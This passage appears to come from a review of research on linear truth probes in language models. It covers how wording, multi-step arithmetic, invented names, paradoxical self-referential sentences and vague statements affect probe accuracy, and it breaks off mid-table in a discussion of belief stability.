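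Differences in method may explain the conflict with Haller and colleagues' results. Ahmad and colleagues prompted the model for a verdict and read the activation just before it answered, while Haller and colleagues read the activation at the end of the bare statement. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that more information is available just before the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues also found that, outside English, probes averaged only 0.76 in the first 30% of a model's layers, compared with about 0.90 in later layers. Three of the six layers that Haller and colleagues tried in the 80-layer Llama are in that first 30%.

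### Unfamiliar is not borderline

None of this is yet evidence about the boundary between true and false. "In France, the city of Paris is" has an unusual word order, but it is as clearly true as the ordinary version. "A man 178 centimetres tall is tall" is a borderline claim in ordinary English. The first sentence may be harder for a model to process, and the second harder to classify. A misspelled sentence may also score close to the probe's threshold, even though the misspelling brings the statement no closer to changing from true to false.

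In the earlier model of a noisy probe, odd wording plausibly increases the noise, whereas a borderline statement lies close to the boundary. Either can produce the same overall error rate, but they affect different statements. Suppose that typos double the noise in a probe's estimate of river lengths from 20 kilometres to 40. For rivers 40 kilometres from the boundary, the error rate rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. For rivers 5 kilometres away, it rises only from 40.1% to 45.0%, because the probe's accuracy was already close to chance. If Haller and colleagues' typos had this effect, most of the added errors would have been on clear cases, which make up most of True-False.

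The two causes can still interact. Doubling the noise widens the zone in which the probe errs more than 10% of the time from 26 to 51 kilometres on either side of the boundary. A statement that was outside the zone when spelled correctly could fall inside it once misspelled. To measure the interaction, researchers would have to vary wording and distance from the boundary separately, for example by adding the same typos to statements about rivers of 510, 550 and 900 kilometres. Haller and colleagues did not sort their statements in this way.

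Correcting the spelling before the model reads the sentence should remove the extra noise, since the intended statement can usually be worked out from the text. But the 510-kilometre river would still be just 10 kilometres from the boundary, however carefully someone wrote the sentence.

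## Statements that take more steps to check

The equation "(37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13" is true, correctly written and as definite as the sentence about Paris. But checking it takes three operations, and the model has to keep the results of the first two for the third. If a probe misclassifies the equation, the model may not have finished the calculation. Poulis and colleagues studied such failures with nine sets of statements, graded by how many operations it takes to check a statement. The table shows how well refitted probes did on each set in Llama-3.1-8B.

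| What the model has to check | Example of the form | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Rome is in Italy | Almost perfect from early or middle layers |
| One fact and a negation | The city of Rome is not in Japan | Almost perfect from early or middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Rome is in Italy and Osaka is in Japan | Almost perfect from early or middle layers |
| A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Milan | AUROC about 1 |
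| A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Osaka, Milan, Lima, Oslo | AUROC about 0.75, in late layers |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy and 1 in Japan: Rome, Osaka, Milan, Lima, Oslo, Quito | True and false overlap heavily |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | True and false separate, but only in later layers |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | True and false overlap |
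| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | True and false overlap more |

The statements about cities all rely on the same kind of knowledge, so more obscure facts do not explain why the longer lists are harder. The equations use whole numbers from 1 to 99, and each false one is off by 1 to 10. Half the statements in every set are true. Poulis and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the last token at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Fixed probes failed on counting over longer lists in all four models.

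### What refitting recovers

A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of about 1 on new two-city lists, but only about 0.6 on five-city lists. A probe trained on five-city lists reached about 0.75 on them. Retraining thus recovered roughly 0.15 of the 0.4 drop, the part lost because the first probe's direction did not carry over to longer lists. The remaining 0.25 seems to be lost because true and false statements are less linearly separable for five-city lists.

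The equations followed a similar pattern. Probes trained on equations with one operation did well on new equations of the same kind, worse on those with two operations and worse still on those with three. Probes trained on two operations still reached only about 0.65 on three. Some of this loss is probably also because true and false equations became harder to separate. Their activations overlapped more with each added operation, even when Poulis and colleagues plotted them along a direction fitted to that set of equations.

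To find out where counting becomes a problem, Poulis and colleagues also tested lists of three and four cities. The AUROC of refitted probes dropped at three cities and fell very little further at four. If each extra city made the statement harder to judge, the decline should have been more gradual. They suggest that the model can judge two-city lists without counting, because it only has to check that Rome and Milan are both in Italy, which is no harder than checking two facts joined by "and".

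This shortcut could also explain the poor transfer. A probe trained on two-city lists may learn to detect whether any city fails to match the country. In the five-city example, Osaka, Lima and Oslo all fail to match, yet the statement is true.

Harder statements also tend to be longer, so length might explain some of the loss. But going from three cities to five reduced accuracy much less than going from two to three, even though it added more words.

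### Asking the model to judge

In these experiments the model only read the statement. Poulis and colleagues repeated them with "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Refitted probes then did worse on three-operation equations and on the longer lists, although Jang and colleagues had found that such a request made more information about correctness available. For equations with one or two operations, AUROC rose gradually and peaked in the final layers with the question, but jumped at a particular layer without it. Simple facts were easy to classify with or without the question.

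Adding the question also changed the truth directions. Directions fitted with and without it had low cosine similarity, while different wordings of the question produced similar directions. A probe trained on bare equations lost considerable accuracy when tested with the question added, especially in the layers where a probe could first detect whether a bare equation was true.

However, the question helped probes transfer from one subject to another. Probes trained on equations were of limited use for statements about cities without the question, but adding it made them almost perfect on single facts, negations and pairs of facts in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Gemma models, the improvement was larger for probes trained on counting. Transfer to the counting tasks stayed poor under every prompt.

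Two control prompts help explain the change. The first put four unrelated words before the statement and kept "Answer:" at the end. Its results across layers looked much like those for bare statements, so extra words and a different last token are not enough to cause the shift. The second told the model to read the sentence. This moved the truth directions but didn't improve transfer in the same way, so the request for a judgement seems to matter.

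One possible explanation is that a model preparing a yes-or-no answer represents arithmetic and factual statements in a common form, and the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. Poulis and colleagues did not measure the models' answers, so their results cannot distinguish this explanation from a more general representation of truth.

### Has the model lost the information?

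Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are largely limited to statements the model can judge by recalling facts. Their results support this for linear probes on the last token, but are weaker evidence that the activations lack information about whether other statements are true.

One reason is that the refitted probes were trained on only 700 to 1,400 statements, which may be too few when the signal is weak. If the noise were equally large in every direction and the best linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on five-city lists, a difference-of-means probe trained on 1,400 lists would reach only about 0.75, because small errors in thousands of weights add up. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the shortfall may well be smaller. Training on several thousand more lists would show how much of the loss remains.

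Equations also pose a problem for linear probes, which compute a single weighted sum. Suppose the model encodes the stated answer minus the right one. This difference is 0 for true equations and might be −4 or 7 for false ones. No threshold separates the two groups, and a linear probe that uses the difference will have an AUROC of about 0.5. A non-linear probe could use the size of the difference without its sign. A claim that "exactly 2" cities are in Italy poses the same problem, because the count can be too high or too low. A linear probe can classify such statements only if the model has already converted the difference into a signal for whether the two numbers match.

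Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found a related problem in Gemma 2 2B, one of the four models in the graded experiments. They gave the model pairs of three-digit numbers to add and tried to read the first digit of the correct total from the activation at the equals sign. The model had answered half of the selected problems incorrectly. A probe that estimated the digit as a number, using a single weighted sum of the activation's values, performed poorly. A small neural network, a logistic regression with separate weights for each digit, and a probe that treated the digits as points on a circle all exceeded 90% accuracy in the last layers.

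Sun and colleagues think the successful probes refined partial, noisy information that the model had computed about the total, rather than adding the two numbers themselves. The digits of the two numbers were already readable at layer 5, with accuracies from 88% to 100%, but the first digit of the total became readable only in much deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the digits of the two numbers were readable. The experiment covered only single additions, but it shows that the correct answer can be largely recoverable when the model gets the sum wrong.

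A model may also compute an answer in layers too late to use it for checking. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect errors such as "5 + 8 = 16". The models relied on components in the lower to middle layers that compare the numbers in the text, but they computed the sum mainly in higher layers. Adding activations from higher layers into lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors. A probe on a late layer could therefore have access to a result that the model computed too late for its own check.

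### Written solutions and other difficulty tests

Difficulty does not always lower the AUROC of a refitted probe. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve problems from MATH, which has five difficulty levels. Each model wrote out a solution and then judged it. A small neural network used the model's activations during judging to predict whether the answer was correct. Across the 15 combinations of model and level, the share of wrong answers ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%, but AUROC stayed between 0.810 and 0.936. These results show no sign of a collapse on hard problems, though Gulati and Wunder give no confidence intervals for the separate levels.

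The written solutions may explain the contrast with the graded equations, because a model that has written down an intermediate result can look it up in the text instead of keeping it in its activations. The probes also had the advantage of being non-linear and training on about 7,000 solutions per model. In a comparison of 84 configurations, the neural network beat logistic regression every time. Even with the best settings for each, it led by at least 0.054 AUROC, although the two methods differed in other ways besides linearity.

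When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on MATH and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, or did the reverse, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the target set. The models' numerical precision and maximum reply length also changed, so the new problems may not be the only cause of the drop.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found an even larger drop for fixed probes. They read the activation at the end of a question, before the model had begun to answer, and predicted whether it would answer correctly. They trained difference-of-means probes on trivia questions and tested them on other material in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

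| Test questions | AUROC of the trivia probe |
|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Winners of Olympic events | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

Probes trained on each kind of question did reasonably well on new questions of the same kind, including the GSM8K word problems. Much of the drop on GSM8K therefore came from using a direction learned on other kinds of questions. The Olympic questions were often the hardest even for probes trained on them, which suggests that true and false statements were also somewhat harder to separate there.

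A probe that predicts a model's success might only be detecting how hard a question is. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes could estimate how hard problems were for people, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, with correlations that fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when GPT-OSS reasoned at greatest length. Gulati and Wunder's probes must have detected something more specific than difficulty to get their results within each MATH level, where problems are roughly similar in difficulty.

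### Difficulty is not closeness

A probe can misclassify a false equation because the equation takes several steps to check or because its answer is close to the correct one. For example, "37 + 15 = 53" takes one step and is off by 1, while "(37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 900" takes three steps and is off by 887. The graded experiments do not separate these two sources of error. Their false equations are off by 1 to 10 whether they have one operation or three, and Poulis and colleagues sort their results by task, layer, prompt and list length but not by how far off the equations are.

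Sorting the probe's errors by how far the stated answer is from the correct one would help identify their cause. Suppose a model's internal result is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, and a probe accepts an equation when the stated answer is within 4 of that result. The probe will wrongly accept 79% of equations that are off by 1, 37% of those off by 5 and 2% of those off by 10. If the model has not computed a result, the error rate should be about the same however far off the stated answer is.

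The existing test sets are too small for this comparison. Each has 300 equations, which leaves about 15 false ones for each size of miss. An error rate of 30% on 15 equations has a standard error of 12 percentage points. A better test would use several hundred equations for each combination of miss and number of operations, and include misses much larger than 10. It should also record which digits are correct. "37 + 15 = 62" misses by 10 but has the right last digit, so it might be harder for a model to reject than an answer that misses by 7.

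Zhong, Li and Lai (2026), in *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, tested Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options instead of writing text. They measured its decisions rather than probing its activations, and they varied the number of steps in a problem separately from how close the wrong answers were to the right one. When all three suggested answers were wrong, Jev correctly chose "none" in 66% of problems with one operation but in only 4% of those with two. In a separate test on stock-keeping problems, it chose "none" in 20% of problems when the suggestions were off by 1 to 5, and in 88% when they were off by 195 to 200. But when Jev instead judged each suggestion true or false, it rejected all three in 100% of the problems with the smallest misses and only 84% of those with the largest. The form of the question can therefore affect whether near misses are harder to reject.

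Near misses were harder for the trained fact-checking models in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026). The standard version was 88% accurate on claims with a figure changed by up to 10%. Additional training on altered claims removed much of this difficulty, raising accuracy on near misses to 95%. The gains were smallest where the figure had changed by more than 100%.

The most direct evidence on how the closeness of two numbers affects linear probes comes from Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. They trained probes to estimate each number from its own activation, then compared the estimates. When the numbers were less than about 15% apart, this method was no better than guessing.

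Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the last token of the question to predict directly which number was larger. Its overall accuracy ranged from 93.5% to 98.9% across models. It too made more errors on close pairs, but in four of the seven models it did much better on them than comparing the estimates did, so at least some of the errors from comparing estimates in those models were avoidable.

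## Statements that are neither true nor false

"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" reads like a sentence about a real city, but a computer program made up both names. There is no fact to look up, and no model can have learned the answer. A two-way probe will still label the sentence true or false, because every score falls on one side of the probe's threshold.

A single number is not enough to describe statements that are neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad represent what a model has learned about a statement with two numbers, its support for the statement and its support for the negation. Suppose support of at least 0.8 is sufficient. A statement with supports of 0.95 and 0.01 then counts as true for the model, and one with 0.01 and 0.95 counts as false. The sentence about Staakess might have supports of 0.03 and 0.02, so it would count as neither. A two-way probe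 in effect assumes that the two supports sum to 1, so it treats weak support for a statement as strong support for its negation.

A linear probe can give statements that are neither true nor false scores far from the middle. Suppose true statements have activations around (2, 0), false ones around (−2, 0) and invented ones around (1.5, 6). A probe trained on the true and false statements uses only the first entry, so it gives the invented statements scores around 1.5 and confidently classifies them as true, although they lie far from both groups.

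When a score falls near 0.5, the probe's other scores can help show whether the model is undecided or the probe is uninformative. If a probe scores every statement between 0.48 and 0.52, it has probably found nothing. If most of its scores are correct and close to 0 or 1, a few near 0.5 are better evidence that the model is undecided about those statements.

### Making up cities, drugs and words

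Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on about 22,700 statements. Their three datasets cover where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean, and each contains affirmative and negated statements. Statements that are neither true nor false make up 24% of the city dataset, 14% of the medical dataset and 41% of the word dataset.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names with a program that split real names into overlapping groups of letters and counted how often each group followed another. If "il" follows "bi" in 30 of the 100 places where "bi" occurs, the program continues "bi" with "il" 30% of the time. It built most names from groups of three letters and country names from pairs. The researchers then removed any name that turned up in a geographical database or a web search, which left 219 of 500 invented cities. They paired these cities with invented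 countries at random. The medical dataset has sentences such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

### A probe with three answers

"The city of Riga is in Latvia" cannot be true or false until the word "Latvia" completes the claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a probe that searches for the informative tokens during training instead of always reading the last token.

Each label has its own probe. The probe for "true" starts as a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. Every token in a "false" or "neither" statement counts as a negative example. For true statements, training constrains only the average token score, because it isn't yet clear which tokens matter. If one token out of n should score 1 and the others −1, the average is (2 − n)/n, or −0.75 for a statement of eight tokens.

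This classifier then scores each token of the true statements. The tokens that score highest and belong to the part that completes the claim, here "Latvia", become positive examples. All the others become negative examples. A second support vector machine is then trained on these new labels, and this is the finished probe for "true". The probes for "false" and "neither" are built the same way.

A formula called softmax turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After rescaling each score to z,

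p(label) = e^z(label) / (e^z(true) + e^z(false) + e^z(neither)).

The last step, conformal prediction, replaces the single most probable label with a set of labels. It relies on a separate group of labelled statements, the calibration set. For each possible label of a new statement, it computes how badly that label fits:

misfit = (1 − (p(label) − highest p among the other labels)) / 2.

It then finds the share of calibration statements whose correct labels fitted at least as badly as the label being tested, counting the new statement as one of them. If the share is above 10%, the label stays in the set. The table shows the calculation for the sentence about Staakess, with invented scores and 999 calibration statements.

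| Label | Score z | Probability | Misfit | Share that fit at least as badly | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1.2 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 2.0% | No |
| False | −0.6 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 2.5% | No |
| Neither | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 31.1% | Yes |

The set contains only "neither", so the probe gives that answer. Now suppose the sentence about Tiztoutine scores 0.4 for true, 0.3 for false and −1.5 for neither, which gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. If the corresponding shares are 13%, 11% and 5%, the set contains both "true" and "false", and the probe abstains. It also abstains when the set is empty, meaning that even the best label fits worse than correct labels usually do. For a middling statement, a probe that often makes mistakes tends to return several labels, while a very accurate one tends to return none.

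With a cutoff of 10%, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over statements like those in the calibration set. If one statement in ten is borderline, a probe could miss the correct label on every borderline statement and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't hold if someone calibrates the probe on statements about cities and uses it on statements about drugs. It applies to all the sets together, so sets with a single label can be correct less than 90% of the time. If 20 of 100 sets contain all three labels and the other 80 contain one label each, 10 of them wrong, then 90% of all the sets contain the correct label, but only 87.5% of the single-label sets do.

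### How the probes treated invented names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad adapted probes trained only on true and false statements so that they could also label statements "neither". They used conformal prediction, which gives each statement a set of plausible labels, and counted a statement as "neither" if its set contained both labels or none. This works only if invented statements score near the middle, because an extreme score always fits one of the two labels.

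In Gemma-2-9B, a difference-of-means probe correctly classified about 90% of the true and false statements about real cities. It labelled 66% of the statements about invented cities false, 7% true and only 27% neither. In the chat version of the same model, an equally accurate probe labelled 79% of the invented-city statements true, 19% false and 2% neither. This reversal between two closely related models suggests that the position of these statements along the truth direction is largely accidental.

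Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared probes using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification into the three groups and 0 for guessing. The table gives averages over the models, using the best layer for each. The last column shows the range for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other two.

| Probe | Cities | Drugs | Words | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
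| Two-way, difference of means | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.21–0.43 |
| Three-way, last token only | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.61–0.77 |
| Three-way with token search, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Three-way with token search, abstentions left out | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |

The biggest improvement comes from adding a third class for statements that are neither true nor false. The two-way probe does worst on words, where such statements are most common, and the third class helps most there. The token search adds little when the user knows where the statement ends. When all statements are scored, the elaborate probe is slightly worse than the simple three-way probe on the dataset it was trained on and slightly better on new ones. Most of its apparent lead on new datasets comes from leaving out the statements on which it abstained.

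The search helps when a probe has to judge a whole text without knowing which token completes the claim. In this test on new datasets, the elaborate probe did as well as before, but the simple three-way probe fell to between 0.24 and 0.40 and the two-way probe to below 0.05. The test puts the simpler probes at a disadvantage, because they had learned only from last tokens and now had to give the label with the highest score at any token, but it still shows a practical weakness. In one example, a two-way probe correctly labelled a statement false at its full stop, then switched to "true" at the question mark of a question that followed.

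### Are true and false opposites?

The three-way probe has one direction for "true" and another for "false". Their effective rank measures how many independent directions they span. It would be 1 if the two were exact opposites and 2 if they were perpendicular and of equal length. The average was 1.93 for the probe with token search and 1.73 for the simpler probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad infer that models represent truth and falsehood as related but separate, rather than as two ends of one axis.

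However, the probes' training method could produce the same figure even if truth and falsehood were exact opposites. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and those that are neither at (0, 1.73), so that the three groups are equally far apart. True and false statements then differ only in the first coordinate. But the probe for "true" must separate true statements from both other groups, and the direction that does so with the widest gap is (1.5, −0.87). For the "false" probe, that direction is (−1.5, −0.87). The two directions have a cosine of −0.5 and, by the usual definition, an effective rank of 1.93.

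The token search would bring the two directions even closer, because both probes must also reject tokens such as "the" and "city". That could explain why the directions were less opposed in the elaborate probe than in the simple one. A fairer test would first remove from both directions the part that separates incomplete claims and statements that are neither true nor false from the rest, and then compare what remains.

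Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the truth direction affects what a model writes. They cut off each statement before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and either added the direction to the final token's activation or subtracted it. They then compared the change in the log-probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length. For example, if adding the direction raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.6 and subtracting it lowers the log-probability by 0.5, the difference is 1.1. If the difference for the random ending is 0.3, the effect specific to the correct ending is 0.8.

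At the higher of two steering strengths, this effect was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 24 for the difference-of-means direction. The direction from the elaborate probe is therefore more closely tied to the model's output. However, the test counts effects of either sign, so it does not establish that adding the direction makes correct endings more likely. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not steer along the direction for "neither", so there is no comparable evidence that the models use that signal.

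### Ignorance or unfamiliar names?

An invented name guarantees that a model has no information about a city, but that doesn't mean a statement is neither true nor false whenever a model lacks information about it. Tiztoutine, for example, is in Morocco. If a model has never come across the town, "neither" correctly describes what the model represents, but the statement that Tiztoutine is in Morocco is still true. It is also unclear whether statements about invented cities lack a truth value. On one philosophical view, an affirmative claim about something that doesn't exist is false, and its negation, such as "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate", is true. The dataset labels both as neither.

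The third signal may reflect strange names rather than ignorance. Every statement labelled neither true nor false in these datasets contains two invented names, while the true and false statements contain none, so a probe that only detected strange names would classify the third group perfectly. The invented names are easier to detect because the real ones are fairly well known. The cities have at least 30,000 inhabitants, and the medical dataset leaves out drugs and diseases that are missing from large collections of text. A probe that succeeds on new datasets could still be detecting strange names, because an invented drug name is strange in much the same way as an invented city name.

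Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying familiarity and ignorance independently. "The number of people in Paris at this moment is even" uses familiar words, but no model could determine whether it is true. "Staakess is in Marbate or it is not" uses invented names but is true by logic alone. A probe for ignorance should label the Paris sentence neither and the Staakess sentence true, while a detector of strange names would label only the Staakess sentence neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad caution that their invented statements may not capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. They suggest using facts from after a model's training, which could be stated with ordinary names.

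### What a third signal would do to the margin

The definition of "neither" also covers statements about which a model has a good deal of information. Suppose a model estimates a river's length at 505 kilometres, give or take 20. Its support for "This river is longer than 500 kilometres" might be 0.6, with 0.4 for the negation. Both figures are below 0.8, so the statement counts as neither, as does the one about Staakess, where the figures are 0.03 and 0.02. The invented names represent only cases like Staakess, where the model has hardly any evidence, and not cases like the river, where the evidence is almost balanced.

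If the third signal responds only to missing evidence, it would help researchers measure a margin but would not make it smaller. They could set aside the statements about which the model has no information and look at the errors that remain near the boundary. The statement about the river's length would stay in the test, and a noisy estimate of that length would cause the probe to misclassify it as often as before.

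The signal might also respond to balanced evidence. Suppose a probe estimates river lengths with a standard deviation of 20 kilometres and labels a river "neither" when the estimate is between 480 and 520. For a river of 510 kilometres, a two-way probe with its threshold at 500 would wrongly reject the claim that the river is longer than 500 kilometres 31% of the time. The three-way probe would wrongly reject it 7% of the time, but would label it "neither" another 62% of the time. It makes fewer outright errors because it labels most cases "neither", although the activations contain no more information than before.

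The boundary at 500 kilometres has also become two, at 480 and 520. For a river close to 520 kilometres, small errors in the estimate can switch the answer between "true" and "neither". If Williamson's argument applies to probes at all, it applies at both boundaries.

### Sentences about the probe itself

Sentences about a probe's own output can cause trouble even when they involve no ignorance or borderline cases. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma gives the example "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". Either answer from the probe is wrong, because the sentence is false if the probe answers "true" and true if it answers "false". Jansma concludes that no probe can be right about every sentence in a language that can describe that probe and its outputs.

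If a sentence states that a probe's score for it evaluates to FALSE, the probe will misclassify it. If the probe answers "false", the sentence is true, and if it answers "true", the sentence is false. The same holds for a neural network or a person who writes down "true" or "false". A contradiction arises only if we assume that the probe is always right, although Jansma calls the case a paradox. Adding a third label, "neither", doesn't help, because a probe that gives this answer has not scored the sentence as FALSE, which makes the sentence false.

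The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", has no agreed truth label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* explains that it remains paradoxical even for those who deny that every sentence is true or false. If it is neither, it is not true, which is what it states.

Allowing degrees of truth partly resolves the liar paradox. If the liar sentence is true to degree x, it should also be true to degree 1 − x, so x must be 0.5. But Jansma points out that the problem returns with the sentence "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is fully true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or more, it is fully false and should score 0. An ordinary probe's outputs also lie between 0 and 1, but that does not make them degrees of truth in this sense, so a score of 0.5 on the liar sentence would not show that the probe had detected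 the paradox.

Jansma also tried such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe was trained on 120 sentences and was 94% accurate on 36 others. It correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for the paradoxical sentences were erratic. This result adds little to the argument, because the model had no information about the probe that the sentences described.

The argument proves that every probe makes at least one error, but not that every probe gets the same sentence wrong. If one probe labels the sentence about itself "false", the sentence is true, and a second probe reading the same activations could correctly label it "true". The first probe's error is also a clear one, because once that probe has labeled the sentence, the sentence is as definitely true as the one about Paris.

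## Borderline and ambiguous statements

"A man 178 centimetres tall is tall" is a borderline statement, and measuring him more precisely would not settle it. Égré and Spector (2024) point out in *Explaining vague language* that a person can know someone's exact height and still be unsure whether she counts as tall. "Lima is in the United States" is ambiguous, because it is false of the capital of Peru and true of a city in Ohio, but knowing which Lima the speaker means settles it. "580 is larger than 5.7 × 10²" is true and has one reading and a precise cutoff, although the two numbers differ by less than 2%.

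Research on truth probes has mostly avoided borderline and ambiguous statements. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) and Marks and Tegmark's work are both limited to simple, unambiguous ones.

### What a good probe should output

The statement comparing the two nearly equal numbers is unambiguously true, but a well-calibrated probe that can't distinguish which number is larger should score it near 0.5.

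An ambiguous statement needs a separate score for each reading. If the context makes it 70% likely that "Georgia borders Turkey" is about the country, a probe could average the two readings and output 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. But a probe could also output 0.7 for an unambiguous statement of moderate uncertainty, even if the model represents both readings of the Georgia statement with complete confidence. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by also scoring "The country of Georgia borders Turkey" and "The state of Georgia borders Turkey".

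A probe's correct output for a vague statement depends on what vagueness is. Williamson defends the view that "tall" has a sharp cutoff, perhaps at 177.4 centimetres, which our powers of discrimination are too limited to find. Others hold that a borderline statement has no truth value. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) explains a third view, which treats truth as a matter of degree, from 0 for definitely false to 1 for definitely true.

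| View of vagueness | Best output for the 178-centimetre man | Is the verdict "true" a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp line that nobody can locate | A probability, near 0.5 if the line could easily be on either side of him | Only if he is below the line, which nobody could check |
| No truth value | "Neither", which requires a three-way probe | Yes, and so is "false" |
| Degrees of truth | His degree of tallness, perhaps 0.5 | Partly, since it rounds 0.5 up to 1 |

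The same score can therefore be excellent or poor. If the cutoff for "tall" is 177.4 centimetres, the man is tall, and a score of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. If he is instead tall to degree 0.5, the same score has an error of 0.

Contradictions can help separate these possibilities. If "tall" has a sharp cutoff, "He is tall and he is not tall" is false, so a good probe should score it near 0. If truth comes in degrees, the usual rule is that a sentence joined by "and" is as true as its less true half, which gives 0.5 when each half is half true. However, Égré and Spector note that people sometimes apply both "tall" and "not tall" to the same borderline case, so a middling score might only reflect how people talk.

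### Treating fiction as fact

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study relevant to borderline and ambiguous statements, although it was not designed to test them. It uses a method called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth) to examine whether a model or probe still classifies true statements as true when statements about things that don't exist start to count as true as well. The first version of the study, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), covered 16 models and used only probes. The revised version covers 21 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and adds prompting.

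Dies and colleagues started with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about cities, drugs and words, including those with invented names. They added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and a second set of invented names that follow the letter patterns of fictional names. A model's training texts probably mention Bikini Bottom but not the invented places.

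For the probe experiment, they first trained a baseline probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group, such as the invented statements, as true and trained the probe again. Both probes judged the same held-out true statements, and the result was

retraction rate = (true statements accepted before but rejected after) / (true statements accepted before).

If the baseline probe accepts 600 true statements and the retrained one rejects 30 of those, the rate is 0.05.

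Each prompt in the prompting experiment contained 100 of the relabelled statements, followed by a test statement that the model had to classify as true, false or neither. A true statement counted as a retraction if the model classified it as true without the 100 statements but as false or neither with them.

The table gives the median prompting rate across models and the combined probe rate over all 21 models, which was calculated from the published counts.

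| Statements treated as true | Cities, prompted | Cities, probe | Words, prompted | Words, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, patterned on real names | 0.51 | 0.008 | 0.49 | 0.051 |
| Invented, patterned on fictional names | 0.53 | 0.009 | 0.67 | 0.057 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.022 | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| Fictional, only those true in the story | 0.17 | 0.018 | 0.29 | 0.049 |

Median rates for prompting often exceeded 0.5. For the probe, the medians stayed below 0.02 on cities, 0.04 on drugs and 0.08 on words.

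### Why the rates are not comparable

The two experiments change different things, so comparing them does not show that models represent truth far more stably than they report it. Retraining a probe moves the line it draws through the model's activations but leaves the activations unchanged. The new training set still contains well over a thousand true statements labelled true, so the retrained probe is likely to keep classifying similar statements as true. Adding 100 sentences to a prompt changes the activations themselves, and nothing in the prompt marks real statements as true.

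Relabelling also makes the probe accept more statements as true. When the invented statements patterned on real names counted as true, the retrained probe accepted 52% to 63% of the true statements that the baseline probe had rejected, depending on the dataset. A probe that accepts more statements overall will naturally retract few that the baseline had accepted.

The low rates also depend on the kind of probe. Dies and colleagues obtained them with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's token-searching probe. With a difference-of-means probe, the two invented sets raised the retraction rate on words to 0.13 and 0.20. Dies and colleagues attribute these higher rates to that probe's sensitivity to the averages of its training data, not to instability in the models.

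Dies and colleagues included a control that treated lists of random numbers, with the same statistics as real activations, as true. For statements about words, this control gave the main probe a retraction rate of 0.048, almost as high as the rate for invented statements. For statements about cities, fictional statements caused more than twice as many retractions as invented ones. The claim that unfamiliar names are especially disruptive therefore rests mainly on the prompting results. Those results held when the researchers added fewer sentences to the prompt, or when they used a prompt containing true statements as the baseline instead of an empty one.

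A fairer comparison would keep the baseline probe fixed and apply it to each test statement after adding the same 100 sentences to the model's input. If the probe's scores fell when the model's answers changed, the added text must have changed how the activations represent the statement. If only the answers changed, the cause would more likely be in later layers.

### Which true statements gave way

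To find patterns among the retracted statements, Dies and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their activations and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, describe how each group differed from nearby statements that had not been retracted. They then merged similar descriptions by hand into six themes.

| Theme | Example | Models (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or obscure concepts | Nard, a plant | 15 |
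| Borderline relations | A violin is a string | 12 |
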